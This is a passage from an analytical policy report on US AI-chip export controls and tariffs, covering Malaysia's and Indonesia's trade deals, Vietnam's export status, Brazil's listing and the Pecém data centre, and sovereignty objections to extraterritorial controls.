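The court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Trump had used for the reciprocal tariffs, does not let a president impose broad tariffs. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* concludes that the ruling removed the legal instrument on which Malaysia's whole agreement depended.

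The United States had capped only the tariff from Trump's April 2025 order, and after the ruling there was no such tariff left to cap. Malaysia's export-control obligations did not depend on the order, so they would still have bound Malaysia if the agreement had been in force, even though the main American concession was worth almost nothing.

Malaysia had not ratified the trade deal, and its new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, soon said it was void rather than on hold, according to The Star's *ART is 'null and void', Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). The government retreated from this position on 16 March and returned to it the next day, according to *The Latest on Southeast Asia*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. But RANE's *Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026) described the deal's legal status as unclear because neither government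 had sent the other a formal notice of termination.

Washington was already rebuilding the tariff threat with a temporary worldwide tariff and investigations under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs against unfair trade practices. One investigation concerned excess industrial capacity in 16 economies, and another concerned whether 60 countries were keeping out goods made with forced labour. On 24 July the United States imposed a forced-labour tariff on Malaysia at the lower rate of 10 percent, according to *Malaysia among 17 economies subject to lower 10% US Section 301 tariff* (The Star, 2026). *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (Yusof, 2026) reported that the lower rate depended on reforms Malaysia had promised.

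Eight months after Malaysia called the old agreement void, both governments were using it again. On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed additional tariffs of up to 18 percent on Malaysian goods over excess capacity. The office was also considering up to 25 percent if it found the consultations and Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports that Johari responded by insisting on the agreement's 19 percent limit.

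Johari's legal case is weak because the cap applied to a different tariff, and the agreement expressly lets each side impose additional tariffs against unfair trade practices. But the dispute gives American officials a new use for the export-control clauses, since they could count alignment on export controls among the commitments they assess before setting final rates in early 2027.

The gap between 18 and 25 percent is large enough to matter. Malaysia exported RM198.65 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, according to MITI, including RM56.2 billion of semiconductors, which come under a separate tariff law. If the higher rate applied to everything else, the extra duty would be

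(198.65 − 56.2) × 0.07 ≈ RM10 billion a year

That is about US$2.4 billion, assuming exports did not fall. With Anwar's more recent, lower export figure of RM100 billion, it would be RM7 billion.

Indonesia did not publicly abandon its deal. In April 2026 Indonesia and the United States signed a defence partnership that builds on it, according to DFDL's *US Indonesia Trade Deal*. Airlangga said in November that American officials had indicated Indonesia would receive a tariff in line with the agreed rate, according to The News International's *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?* (2026). The agreement takes effect 90 days after the governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they choose another date. It is unclear whether they have done so. Either government can withdraw from the agreement on 30 days' notice.

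Vietnam had no final agreement to renounce and kept negotiating. Business representatives hoped for a deal in December, when Vietnam's leader was due at the G20 summit in Florida. Washington was still demanding that Vietnam reduce its trade surplus.

### Vietnam's wait for a better status

Vietnam has been in two restricted country groups: D:1, for national security, and D:3, for concerns about chemical and biological weapons. Because Vietnam was in D:1, the licence requirement for AI chips applied to buyers there from October 2023, without BIS having to accuse the country of diverting chips.

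The AI Diffusion Rule replaced the requirement, but BIS then stopped enforcing the rule, which left the requirement uncertain. Vietnam's status still worried companies. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Vietnam Eyes Strategic Tech Leap* (March 2026) said that this status kept leading AI chips and chipmaking tools out of the country, and that long reviews and legal costs deter suppliers.

The November 2026 rule, which restored the requirement, may treat Vietnam more harshly than Malaysia. Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion for US-headquartered buyers as part of the requirement for the five named countries. If the exclusion does not extend to Country Group D:1, which includes Vietnam, an American cloud company would need a licence to equip a data centre in Vietnam but not in Malaysia.

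Vietnam had been seeking a better status under US export controls. In 2025 it issued a decree on strategic trade control, which set up government oversight of exports and re-exports of weapons-related goods and civilian goods with military uses. The decree helps Vietnam argue that American technology will not be diverted through its territory. It also helps Vietnam meet its existing duties under the UN resolution, so improving its status with the US may not have been its only motive. The decree is evidence that Vietnam has adopted controls, but not of how often officials inspect or stop shipments.

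On 20 February 2026 Vietnam's top leader, To Lam, met Trump at the White House during a visit that also produced $37.2 billion in memoranda of understanding. According to Hanoi, Trump said he would instruct agencies to "soon remove" Vietnam from the control list (AFP in The Star, *Trump to remove Vietnam from restricted tech list, says Hanoi*, 2026). The business council wrote only that Trump would direct agencies to consider the change. In early March the council expected the technical review, clearance by several departments and rulemaking to take many months.

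It is unclear whether BIS has since completed Vietnam's move out of D:1. If Vietnam was still in that group when the November rule came out, buyers there faced a renewed licence requirement nine months after the promise.

Washington moved faster on Cambodia. The White House decided in October 2025 to lift the US arms embargo, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the country from Group D:5 on 3 February 2026, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS amends the EAR to remove arms embargo designation on Cambodia* (2026). That case was simpler because the State Department had already taken Cambodia off its own embargo list, and BIS's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) brought the export rules into line. Vietnam needs a new national security judgement, and officials who doubt its controls have more chances to object.

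Leaving D:1 would not guarantee Vietnam licence-free access to AI chips. BIS could still impose a licence requirement on Vietnam by name, as it has on Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia. But the council expected the change to ease purchases of American military aircraft and chipmaking equipment, and leaving D:3 as well could help with jet engines and civilian nuclear technology. Vietnam might therefore issue a decree to improve its status even if it expected to buy few AI chips.

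### Indonesia after the November 2026 rule

The United States put Indonesia on the licensing list nine months after Indonesia signed its trade agreement. CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026) reports that the Indonesian government first reviewed the possible effects, while analysts warned of damage to investment and operations. By 27 November, the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs was monitoring the rule and had prepared a response (Berlian, *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip dan Server AI ke Indonesia, Begini Respons Komdigi*, 2026). A digital ministry can help data centres adjust to the rule, but controlling re-exports, as the trade agreement requires, would also need customs officers and prosecutors.

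Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that the United States was ready to establish secure AI export cooperation with Indonesia. This is more encouraging than the listing alone, but its value to Indonesia depends on the terms. A framework that specified the checks Indonesia must carry out, and the licences its companies would then receive, would give the clear instructions that the November rule lacks. A general promise to cooperate would add little, because the trade agreement already contains one.

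Indonesia joined BRICS, the group that includes China, Russia, India and Brazil, in January 2025 and signed the American trade deal thirteen months later, which suggests it was hedging. But its BRICS membership is weak evidence about its chip policy, because India belongs to both BRICS and Pax Silica, and neither BRICS nor its members require Indonesia to buy Chinese processors.

The American deal does not require Indonesia to leave BRICS. Washington may end the agreement if Indonesia enters a new bilateral free trade or preferential economic agreement that jeopardises essential US interests, but BRICS is not a bilateral trade agreement, and Indonesia was already a member when it signed the deal. Indonesia's promise to align with American export controls limits hedging more directly, because it would affect how Indonesian companies deal with Chinese customers.

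### Tariffs and chips in one bargain

Washington could offer governments a larger reward by combining tariffs with export controls than by offering chips alone. In the incentive model, a government's expected gain is the sum of its expected gains from tariff relief and chip access.

Combining chip access with lower tariffs also makes it hard to tell which reward led a government to sign. In an invented example, compliance costs each of two governments 40. One expects to gain 15 from chip access and 35 from lower tariffs, while the other expects 45 from chip access and 5 from lower tariffs. Both expect to gain 50 in total, so both sign, and an observer who sees only the signatures can't tell which government signed mainly for the chips.

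If a court then removes the tariff gain, the first government has only 15 left and should withdraw, while the second still has 45 and should stay. A new tariff threat that restores 30 would bring the first government back to 45, enough to make it comply again. Malaysia seems to have acted much like the first government in 2026, disowning the agreement when the original tariffs fell and returning to it when new ones approached.

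This is stronger evidence that tariffs mattered to Malaysia than that chips did not. In March 2026 most Malaysian companies could still buy AI chips without a licence, so disowning the deal put little access at immediate risk. Malaysia also had a new trade minister and faced strong criticism of the deal at home. Indonesia's decision to stay is just as hard to interpret, because it may have wanted chips, expected the tariffs to return or valued defence cooperation. CSIS noted that large concessions also looked less necessary to all these governments because exports to the United States from nearly every country in the region had grown in 2025 despite the tariffs.

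Malaysia's export-control policy changed less than its statements about the deal. Malaysia kept the chip permit after March, perhaps because the permit was easy to maintain and dropping it would have caused problems. In November it told data centres not to deal with Megaspeed and other blacklisted firms, much as the agreement's Entity List clause would have required. Yet MITI said that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls, which contradicts the promise to align with them. Malaysia could also hardly have shared complete import data with Washington, since Johari admitted that the government did not know who was importing the chips.

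The measures Malaysia took in November protected its companies from losing American supplies. The deal's broader duties would have required new powers and records, which no ratified agreement compelled Malaysia to create. American pressure on companies therefore seems to explain Malaysia's conduct that month better than the treaty text.

### A promised upgrade and a threatened downgrade

Vietnam is waiting for Washington to improve its export status, while under the November rule, governments that tolerate evasion risk a lower one. Both incentives formally reward cooperation with a better status, but they differ in who has to act and how quickly.

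An upgrade requires several departments in Washington to agree, and any of them can delay it. Vietnam issued its decree before it received the promise, so it took on the burden of that step without knowing whether the reward would come. A long delay would make further steps less attractive, much as Turkey's reforms slowed when EU membership began to look unlikely.

A downgrade is easier to carry out. The November rule took effect three days after BIS filed it, so a government can believe the threat. It has less reason to believe that compliance will protect it, because Washington listed Malaysia and Indonesia after both had signed agreements to align with U.S. controls. Washington could answer that signing was not enough, since Malaysia never ratified its agreement and Indonesia still had to build a control system, but it has not given that explanation for the listing.

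If BIS removed Vietnam from D:1, it could later put it back or list it by name with a new rule, whereas EU members cannot easily lose their membership. This power would preserve American leverage over Vietnam's enforcement. The same power would give Hanoi a reason to keep looking for other suppliers, because a data centre takes years to pay for itself and a country's export status can change within days.

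## Brazil and licensing without an offer of membership

Singapore was already a founding member of Pax Silica when Washington put it on the November 2026 list, and Malaysia and Indonesia had signed trade agreements with export-control clauses. Brazil had no such agreement and was outside the coalition, and no American invitation to it has become public. Its case therefore shows how a hedging state reacts to conditions on chips when it has no offer of membership to weigh against them.

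### A listing without a Brazilian case

The Commerce Department cited a higher-than-normal risk of diversion for all five countries. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, points out that the department named no Brazilian company and presented no evidence of chips diverted through Brazil, and therefore regards the listing as preventive. Singapore and Malaysia, by contrast, could connect their listings to police investigations and the Megaspeed scandal.

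Early coverage in Brazil was confused. *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (Vargas, 2026) described the effective date as unconfirmed two days before the rule took effect. The subheadline of C-Level Folha's *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* (2026) suggested that the listed countries would lose all access to the most advanced chips, but their companies can still apply for licences.

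The exemption for companies with US headquarters drew more criticism. According to Queiroz, it comes with monthly reports on the equipment, its computing capacity, the quantities and the parties involved. In the opinion article *Brasil na mira da guerra dos chips*, Aragon (2026) argues that treating American and Brazilian buyers differently draws a technological border through the Brazilian market.

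Aragon also notes that when American officials review an application, they can consider how far the buyer's country cooperates with US export enforcement. Brazil's government could therefore help its companies by cooperating, for example by letting American officials check where chips have gone. But Brazil, like the other four countries, does not know how much cooperation would be enough.

### The TikTok data centre at Pecém

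The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) considers a data centre under construction at Pecém, a port in the north-eastern state of Ceará, the most likely reason for the listing. Washington has not given this explanation. Souza's column *Data center no Brasil* also uses the data centre to explain the rule, which it sees as aimed at the computing power that Brazil wants to sell abroad.

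The main customer is ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok. Omnia, a data-centre company backed by the investment firm Pátria, is developing the site with Casa dos Ventos, a Brazilian wind-power company. In December 2025 TikTok announced an investment of more than R$200 billion (about US$38 billion at the time). The partners planned to start with about 200 megawatts of computing equipment and to open in 2027. The site is in an export-processing zone, which gives tax relief to businesses that sell mainly abroad.

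TikTok's best-known use of computing power is choosing which videos to show each user. The November rule exempts such commercial recommender systems, but only from the limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, the exemption does not cover the separate licence requirement for chips sent to Brazil. It also does not appear to change the older requirement for buyers with Chinese headquarters. Which rules apply to ByteDance therefore depends on who acquires the chips.

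| Who acquires advanced AI chips for Pecém | Licence if ByteDance only recommends videos | Licence if ByteDance also trains large AI models there |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance or a subsidiary | Yes, because of its Chinese headquarters and because the chips are going to Brazil | Yes, for the same reasons |
| A Brazilian operator that rents them to ByteDance | Yes, because the chips are going to Brazil | Yes, and also because of the rental limit |
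| An American company that rents them to ByteDance | No, if the sale is reported | Yes, because of the rental limit |

The last column assumes that ByteDance uses more than 12 million TPP for training, which would take very little of the site. The 95 H100 servers that reach this threshold draw about 0.95 megawatts, and

0.95 ÷ 200 ≈ 0.005

so half of one percent of the planned capacity would be enough. An official who wanted to rely on the recommender exemption would have to know what nearly every server in the building was doing. Ordinary servers that store and deliver videos need no AI chips, however, and the partners have not published a breakdown of the equipment.

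The project is a plausible reason for the listing because Brazil, unlike Singapore, is not a trading hub for chips, and little else about its market would obviously put it in the same group as four countries in South-east Asia. But the rental limit applies worldwide, so Washington could have restricted AI training at Pecém without listing Brazil. The listing mainly lets American officials review the project earlier, since a Brazilian operator has to apply before it receives any chips, whatever its tenant plans to do with them.

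Igor Lucena, an economist at the Getulio Vargas Foundation's Brazilian Institute of Economics, attributes the listing to American displeasure with Brazil's regulation of large technology companies and with its government's repeated criticism of the Trump administration (Galão, 2026, *Batalha da IA coloca Brasil na mira de Trump*). Lucena thinks the listing could be one of the harshest sanctions the United States has ever imposed on Brazil.

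This explanation fits the state of relations between the two governments, but it doesn't explain why Washington gave Singapore the same treatment while praising its cooperation. The word "sanction" is also too strong for a rule under which BIS may still approve most sales. Both explanations could be right, since officials worried about Pecém may have been more willing to act against a government they already disliked. No published American document confirms either explanation.

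### Tariffs and digital rules

The dispute began in July 2025, when President Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods. He objected to the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro, the former president then on trial for plotting a coup, and to Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. The same month, the US Trade Representative opened a Section 301 investigation into Brazil's digital trade rules, its central bank's instant-payment system (Pix), ethanol tariffs, deforestation and other matters.

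President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government helped exporters absorb the tariff and did not offer to change the court cases. *Principais medidas do Plano Brasil Soberano* (2025), a summary of the relief plan, describes R$30 billion for cheaper loans, with priority for the companies most dependent on sales to the United States. Borrowers could not reduce their number of jobs.

The research group GEDES (2025) wrote in November that Brazil was also seeking to normalise ties with the United States, partly to reduce the risk of American interference in the 2026 election. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Foreign Minister Mauro Vieira had begun a formal dialogue, with trade as the most immediate concern. According to Brookings' *An unexpected opening for US-Brazil tech cooperation*, the two countries had ample room to work together on AI if the truce lasted, and both presidents had made AI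 a priority.

Washington had removed its extra tariff from Brazilian coffee, beef and some other foods by the end of November 2025. The Supreme Court struck down the legal basis for the rest in February 2026. But in July the US Trade Representative announced a new 25 percent tariff on Brazilian goods, having expanded the list of exemptions after public comments, according to Law360's *USTR Broadens Exemptions Ahead Of 25% Brazil Tariff*. The procedure suggests that the new tariff came out of the Section 301 investigation.

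The chip rule came four months later. *Governo Trump restringe venda de chips e ataca agronegócio do Brasil* (Galão, 2026) reports that by 25 November relations had worsened over both the chip restrictions and American pressure on Brazilian farm exports. Washington had thus restricted chips and imposed tariffs without linking the two in a public offer. Malaysia, by contrast, knew that a promise on export controls was one condition of a lower tariff. Washington has given Brazil no stated reason to expect that passing a permit rule for AI chips would bring a lower tariff or faster licences.

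### The response in Brasília

On 17 November the Brazilian government was still assessing the impact of the US chip restrictions, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Singapore and Malaysia approached American officials that week, but Brazil seems to have made no comparable public approach about chips.

Brazil may have had less reason to hurry than Malaysia. Malaysian data centres already serve many Chinese customers, whereas the Pecém data centre has not opened. The industry analysts quoted in Brazil were also mostly thinking of other countries. Galão's article about Brazil, for example, included remarks to Reuters by Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, who said that operators in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia would now have to know what their customers were computing.

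Brazilian commentators disagreed about who was to blame. Lucena blamed the government's regulation and its criticism of Trump. Aragon blamed several governments that, over decades, had failed to prepare for a dependence that officials knew about. The Bolsonaro family would have trouble using Lucena's argument against Lula, because Eduardo Bolsonaro, one of the former president's sons, had lobbied in Washington in 2025 for sanctions on Brazilian officials.

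The listing came three weeks after Lula beat another of the sons, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, in the presidential run-off of 25 October. Lula's new term begins on 5 January 2027, and by mid-November The Brazilian Report was discussing its most important cabinet posts. A Bolsonaro government would probably have sought closer ties with Trump. Under Lula, a broad change of alignment is unlikely, although new ministers could still bargain over licences.

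With the election over, the government also no longer has to worry about American interference in it, which had been one reason for its caution. On 17 November the lower house was preparing to vote on a bill to regulate large technology companies. The vote gives Washington an early chance to show whether it connects the bill to the chip rule, although the vote was not a response to that rule. An American offer of easier licensing in return for a weaker bill would support Lucena's explanation.

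Money may constrain Lula's new term more than ideology does. The Brazilian Report described a deepening market rout as he failed to reassure investors. A government under budget pressure will find it harder to pay for its own computing power.

### Protected computers in the 1980s

Brazil has faced a Section 301 case over computers before. A 1984 law, extending a policy from the 1970s, reserved much of the small-computer market for Brazilian companies for eight years. The aim was to give local engineers time to learn to design and build the machines. Customers paid more for computers that often lagged behind foreign ones.

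The Reagan administration opened its case in September 1985. In November 1987, after Brazil refused to license Microsoft's MS-DOS operating system because a local company made a similar product, President Reagan announced plans for punitive tariffs on about $105 million of Brazilian exports. Brazil then passed a law that gave software copyright protection and approved a newer version of MS-DOS. Washington suspended the planned tariffs in 1988 without having imposed them. Brazil's protection of its hardware market lasted until 1992, when its government was opening the whole economy to imports.

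American pressure therefore won a specific concession on software, while the larger policy lasted about as long as the 1984 law had provided for. The incentives model predicts roughly this outcome, because Washington's demand on software was clear and Brazil could meet it without giving up much.

Washington pressed Brazil to buy more American computers and software but held back the most powerful machines. It delayed the sale of an IBM supercomputer to the aircraft maker Embraer because officials feared Brazil would use it to develop missiles. It approved the sale in 1990, with safeguards on the computer's use. Like India with its Cray, Brazil could get an advanced machine by accepting limits on it. The November rule serves the same two aims, since it makes advanced chips harder for Brazilian companies to buy and leaves the market open to American companies.

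Protecting the market also achieved less than supporters had hoped. Aragon values the ambition of the 1984 policy but thinks that economic crisis, trade liberalisation and shifting priorities kept Brazil from building a base in the most complex electronics. In December 2025 Brazil's science ministry said that more than 85 percent of the chips used in the country were imported.

### Plans, contracts and spending

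Lula's government has promised more technological independence, and some money has followed. Its AI plan of 2024 envisaged about R$23 billion of investment over four years. Santos Júnior (2026), in *Digital sovereignty and AI governance*, compares the plan with its American counterpart by asking how far sovereignty has moved from a claim to an instrument of policy. A budget table that the Brazilian government published in April 2025 helps to answer this for part of the plan. It sets the planned investment for each action beside the grants available from the national science fund. For the nine consecutive actions from support for small businesses to an AI observatory, the planned total is R$10.4 billion and the grants come to R$483 million:

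483 ÷ 10,446 ≈ 0.05

The other 95 percent could come from loans, development banks or other budgets. One action, AI for the government's industrial policy, accounts for R$9.1 billion of the total and has no grant from the fund. The plan's headline figure is therefore a poor measure of what the government has committed to spend.

The most concrete public project is a supercomputer for the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC), which Queiroz puts at about R$1 billion. At R$5.8 to the dollar and US$300,000 for a server with eight H100s, the whole sum would buy

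1,000,000,000 ÷ 5.8 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 575 servers

or about 4,600 chips. The real number would be lower, because the laboratory also needs storage, networks and cooling. Brazilian researchers would control the machine, but if it uses advanced American chips, the supplier will need a licence to deliver them. Queiroz notes that the government could have the budget and a chosen supplier and still be waiting for Washington. The project thus reduces Brazil's dependence on foreign cloud companies while leaving its dependence on foreign chips intact.

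The government also runs a "sovereign cloud" through its own data-processing companies, Serpro and Dataprev, which keep public data in Brazil but use technology from foreign suppliers. It has made slow progress in producing chips domestically. Jair Bolsonaro's government authorised the closure of the state chip company Ceitec in December 2020, and 110 people left between February and August 2021. Lula reversed the closure in November 2023. Aragon argues that engineering teams take years to rebuild, and Ceitec's revival would not give Brazil a substitute for an H100 in the near future.

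Other policies encourage foreign companies to build data centres. Redata, a tax scheme that Lula created by provisional measure in September 2025, suspended federal taxes on data-centre equipment. In return, operators had to make at least 10 percent of their capacity available to the domestic market, invest in Brazilian research and use clean energy. The measure lapsed in February 2026 while a replacement bill was still before the Senate. In November, Queiroz still described Redata as a stimulus to private investment, though its legal status by then is unclear. The November rule gives American-owned operators an advantage over the Brazilian ones that Redata was also supposed to help, with or without the tax relief.

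In April, Coutinho (2026) objected in *Soberania Cognitiva* that Brazil was giving up billions of reais in tax so that foreign companies could use Brazilian land and energy to build the "cognitive power" of other nations. The objection applies to American data centres as much as to Pecém. Redata's 10 percent condition partly addresses it, but a company could meet that condition by serving Brazilian customers, without giving Brazilian researchers any affordable computing power.

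| Step | Kind of evidence | Direction | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment of the rule's impact | Statement | None | November 2026 |
| LNCC supercomputer | Planned public spending | Brazilian ownership, probably with foreign chips | Before the rule |
| Revival of Ceitec | Government decision | Domestic chip industry | November 2023 |
| Redata | Tax relief | Investment from any country | September 2025 |
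| TikTok data centre at Pecém | Private investment | Closer commercial ties with China | Announced December 2025 |
| Chinese cloud services for government | Reported contracts | Closer commercial ties with China | Before the rule |

The last row comes from a separate C-Level Folha headline, which says that Chinese AI is advancing in Brazil through government contracts and cloud prices that are 40 percent lower. The site published it before news of the listing broke, so those contracts were not a reaction to the rule. A lower price is also reason enough for a ministry to choose a Chinese cloud, whatever the president thinks of Washington.

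Brazil was already drawing closer to Chinese companies and paying for some of its own computing power before November 2026. The rule has not visibly accelerated either trend, but three weeks is too short for a government to change a major purchase. Lucena doubts that Brazil could buy comparable chips elsewhere. If that is right, a quick move to Chinese suppliers would mean accepting worse chips.

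The LNCC purchase should give better evidence. The buyer is a public laboratory with no obvious reason to rent chips to Chinese companies, so the application should be easy to approve if BIS is mainly concerned with diversion. A long delay would suggest that the wider dispute matters too, and would give Brazil's government a practical reason to ask Chinese suppliers for a bid.

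## The sovereignty objections

Critics in Brazil, Malaysia and Europe have objected to American technology controls in the name of sovereignty, but for different reasons. Some object that American law applies to a sale between two local companies. Others object to how Washington ranks countries, what it learns about their customers, which customers it makes them turn away, or how easily it can withdraw supply. These objections need separate answers, because a change that satisfies one critic may not satisfy another.

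### American law on foreign territory

Since 19 November 2026, a company in Penang that sells H100 servers to a local company in Johor has needed an American licence. The objection is that Washington has no right to regulate this sale. On this view, companies answer to the law of the country they operate in unless another state has a genuine connection with what they are doing, and the use of American technology to make a chip is not such a connection.

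European governments made this argument in 1982, after President Reagan extended export controls to stop European companies from supplying a gas pipeline from Siberia. Some of the companies were subsidiaries of American firms, while others only used American technology under licence. The European Community (1982) replied that goods and technology have no nationality, so possessing them does not bring a company under American law. It complained that Washington was forcing European companies to carry out American trade policy.

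Customary international law, which develops from what states do and accept as lawful, recognises several kinds of connection that allow a state to regulate conduct. A state may regulate conduct on its territory, conduct by its nationals, and conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. Under the protective principle, it may act against foreign threats to its security. It may also punish some crimes against its nationals and a few crimes, such as piracy, that concern every state. The American law professor William Dodge, in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)* (2023), doubts that the origin of technology belongs on this list. Nagel, in *Unilateral Extraterritorial Sanctions* (2023), likewise argues that American sanctions of this type exceed the traditional limits.

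How strong the American claim is depends on the transaction.

| Transaction | American connection | Standing in international law |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia ships chips from California to Johor | Territory and nationality | Widely accepted |
| Nvidia itself sells chips made in Taiwan to a buyer in Johor | Nationality of the seller | Widely accepted |
| A Malaysian company resells the chips within Malaysia | Origin of the chips and technology | Contested |
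| A Taiwanese factory makes a chip for a Brazilian designer | American tools in the factory | Contested |
| Washington stops American firms from supplying a company that broke its rules | Territory and nationality | Widely accepted |

Sales by Nvidia's foreign subsidiaries are harder to classify, because a company usually has the nationality of the place where it is incorporated.

One reply is that buyers consent to the conditions. During the pipeline dispute, the Heritage Foundation's *Resisting Pipeline Pressures* pointed out that European firms had signed contracts with American suppliers that regulated technology transfers. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, used similar reasoning in December 2026. According to The Straits Times, he gave the example of a Saudi investor who requires oil produced in Malaysia to be processed in Saudi Arabia. He added that if China imposed conditions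 like the American ones, that would be a matter for the companies.

According to this reply, Washington isn't imposing its law on anyone. That works reasonably well for a buyer who signed a contract, but a later owner of the chips may have signed nothing. The European Community also argued that a company can't sign away its government's right to object, and that a private contract can't give the United States powers it lacks under international law.

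A better defence is that the connection is strong enough under the protective principle. Voetelink (2023), in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*, argues that national security can justify the rules on chips, whereas Washington cited only foreign policy for the 1982 controls. But he concedes that Chinese work on AI is far removed from espionage and counterfeiting, the principle's usual targets, and he wants Washington to explain its security case more fully.

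*Out of Control* (Teter 2026) argues that controls limited to specified products, such as advanced chips, are defensible, while those covering almost anything sold to a blacklisted company probably break international law. One American case concerned hard drives that Seagate had sold to Huawei. The drives were not sensitive, but Seagate had made them with machines derived from controlled technology.

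Washington can also weaken its security case for export controls by bargaining over them. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that extended controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies. Teter describes the suspension as part of a bargain with China for economic concessions, which makes the rule look less like a security measure.

For advanced chips, then, the legal objection is still reasonable only when it concerns resales and foreign factories. Teter notes that foreign governments also have no effective court in which to test it. They can protest, and protests matter because customary law depends on how states react. Dodge points out that Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands did not object to the 2022 chip rules, unlike the Europeans in 1982. Singapore responded to the November rule by reviewing its details with American officials,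 according to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026).

China makes similar claims for its own controls. Its regulation on dual-use goods, in force since December 2024, covers re-exports of Chinese products and some goods made abroad (Yang and Tong, *An Introduction to International Trade*). A hedging state that rejected the American claim on principle would have to reject the Chinese one too.

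### Blocking statutes

A government can go further than protesting and forbid its companies to obey the foreign rule. Since 1996, an EU blocking statute has barred EU companies from complying with certain American sanctions, originally those on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and has let them sue to recover losses. A related American law limits when American companies can join foreign boycotts. The European Community cited this law in 1982 as evidence that the United States would not accept the treatment it was giving Europe.

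In the pipeline dispute, Britain ordered companies to ignore the American controls, and France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. In response, the United States cut Dresser France off from American goods and technology. Reagan lifted the controls on 13 November 1982, less than five months after extending them, once intensive talks had produced an agreement with the allies on trade with the Soviet Union.

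A chip importer would be in a weaker position. If Malaysia passed a blocking statute, an operator in Johor would break Malaysian law if it sought an American licence and American law if it didn't. Washington could then stop Nvidia from supplying the operator, which international law allows. European companies faced this conflict over Iran. The EU extended its blocking statute in 2018 to cover renewed American sanctions, but many large European companies left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the United States.

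### Countries in tiers

Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected in January 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule restricted chip sales to some EU members and not others. Their complaint implies that governments should treat countries alike unless the countries differ in a relevant way, and that the American tiers are unfair because they are not based on such a difference.

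World Trade Organization (WTO) rules give the demand for equality some legal force. Members must generally treat one another's trade equally, with an exception for essential security interests. *Out of Control* cites a WTO panel ruling in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, which held that a member may not relabel its trade interests as security interests.

Washington defends the ranking as having a relevant basis, because the risk of diversion varies between destinations. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the customs law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the Diffusion Rule as aiming to give access to companies and destinations willing to accept safeguards. A ranking based on risk and safeguards need not insult the states placed lower in it.

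This answers the objection for Singapore, which accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue but used 1 percent of its chips. It does not yet do so for Brazil, because the November rule, as The Brazilian Report notes, gives no reason for Brazil's place on the list. The exemption for companies with American headquarters is also hard to defend on risk alone. An American and a Brazilian operator in São Paulo could have the same guards, tenants and records, but only the Brazilian one would have to wait for a licence. American authorities can punish an American company more easily, but a Brazilian operator that accepted audits and penalties could offer much the same assurance. The objection will hold until Washington publishes criteria that any country or company can meet.

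### Reports to a foreign government

A foreign government could use customer lists and server locations to spy or to help its own companies. If American checks require operators to hand over this information, a state that allows the checks fails to protect its firms and citizens.

India made part of this argument in the 1980s, when it objected to surprise inspections of its Cray supercomputer. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in its H20 chip, citing American proposals for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Aarne and Petrie (2025) take this kind of fear seriously in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which studies AI chips with an extra processor that could prove how they had been used. They mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted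 weaknesses in two encryption standards.

The reply is that an operator can prove compliance without handing over its data. Suppose Washington wants to know whether any of an operator's 200 customers are among 1,000 restricted companies. Both sides turn each name into a number *h* using the same public formula. The operator raises its numbers to a secret power *a*, and the American agency raises its own to a secret power *b*, using a form of arithmetic in which nobody can practically work backwards. They exchange the results, and each applies its secret power to the other's numbers. Because

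(hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ

a company on both lists produces the same final number twice, while the other names stay hidden.

This method would miss a new shell company whose name was not on the American list, and the operator could leave a customer out. Somebody would still have to inspect the records, but an auditor from the host country could do that and report only whether the operator had complied.

For checks built into chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries design the processor together and justify each choice. Alternatively, two blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A country outside both blocs could trust it as long as the blocs did not collude. An international body could also take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 of them, the chance of picking at least one would be

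1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The objection therefore holds against current American practice, which relies on licence applications and sellers' reports that go to Washington, but not against verification in general. It does not seem to be Malaysia's main concern, since its trade minister has asked the US for importers' names (CNA, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026), which would mean the two governments sharing more information.

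### A choice against China

Anwar said in November that Malaysia was leaning towards neither China nor the United States, according to AsiaOne's *US chip curbs won't impact Malaysia's China ties, PM says* (2026). This position rests on the argument that a state is entitled to trade with both powers. Washington withholds chips unless local companies turn away Chinese customers, and no other supplier can fully replace those chips. The terms therefore take away a freedom the state already had.

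A defender of conditional access can answer that a supplier may refuse a sale. Dodge quotes the legal scholars Tom Ruys and Cedric Ryngaert, who write that international law gives foreigners no right to economic access to the United States. On this view, Malaysia may trade with whomever it likes, but it has no right to American chips while it does so.

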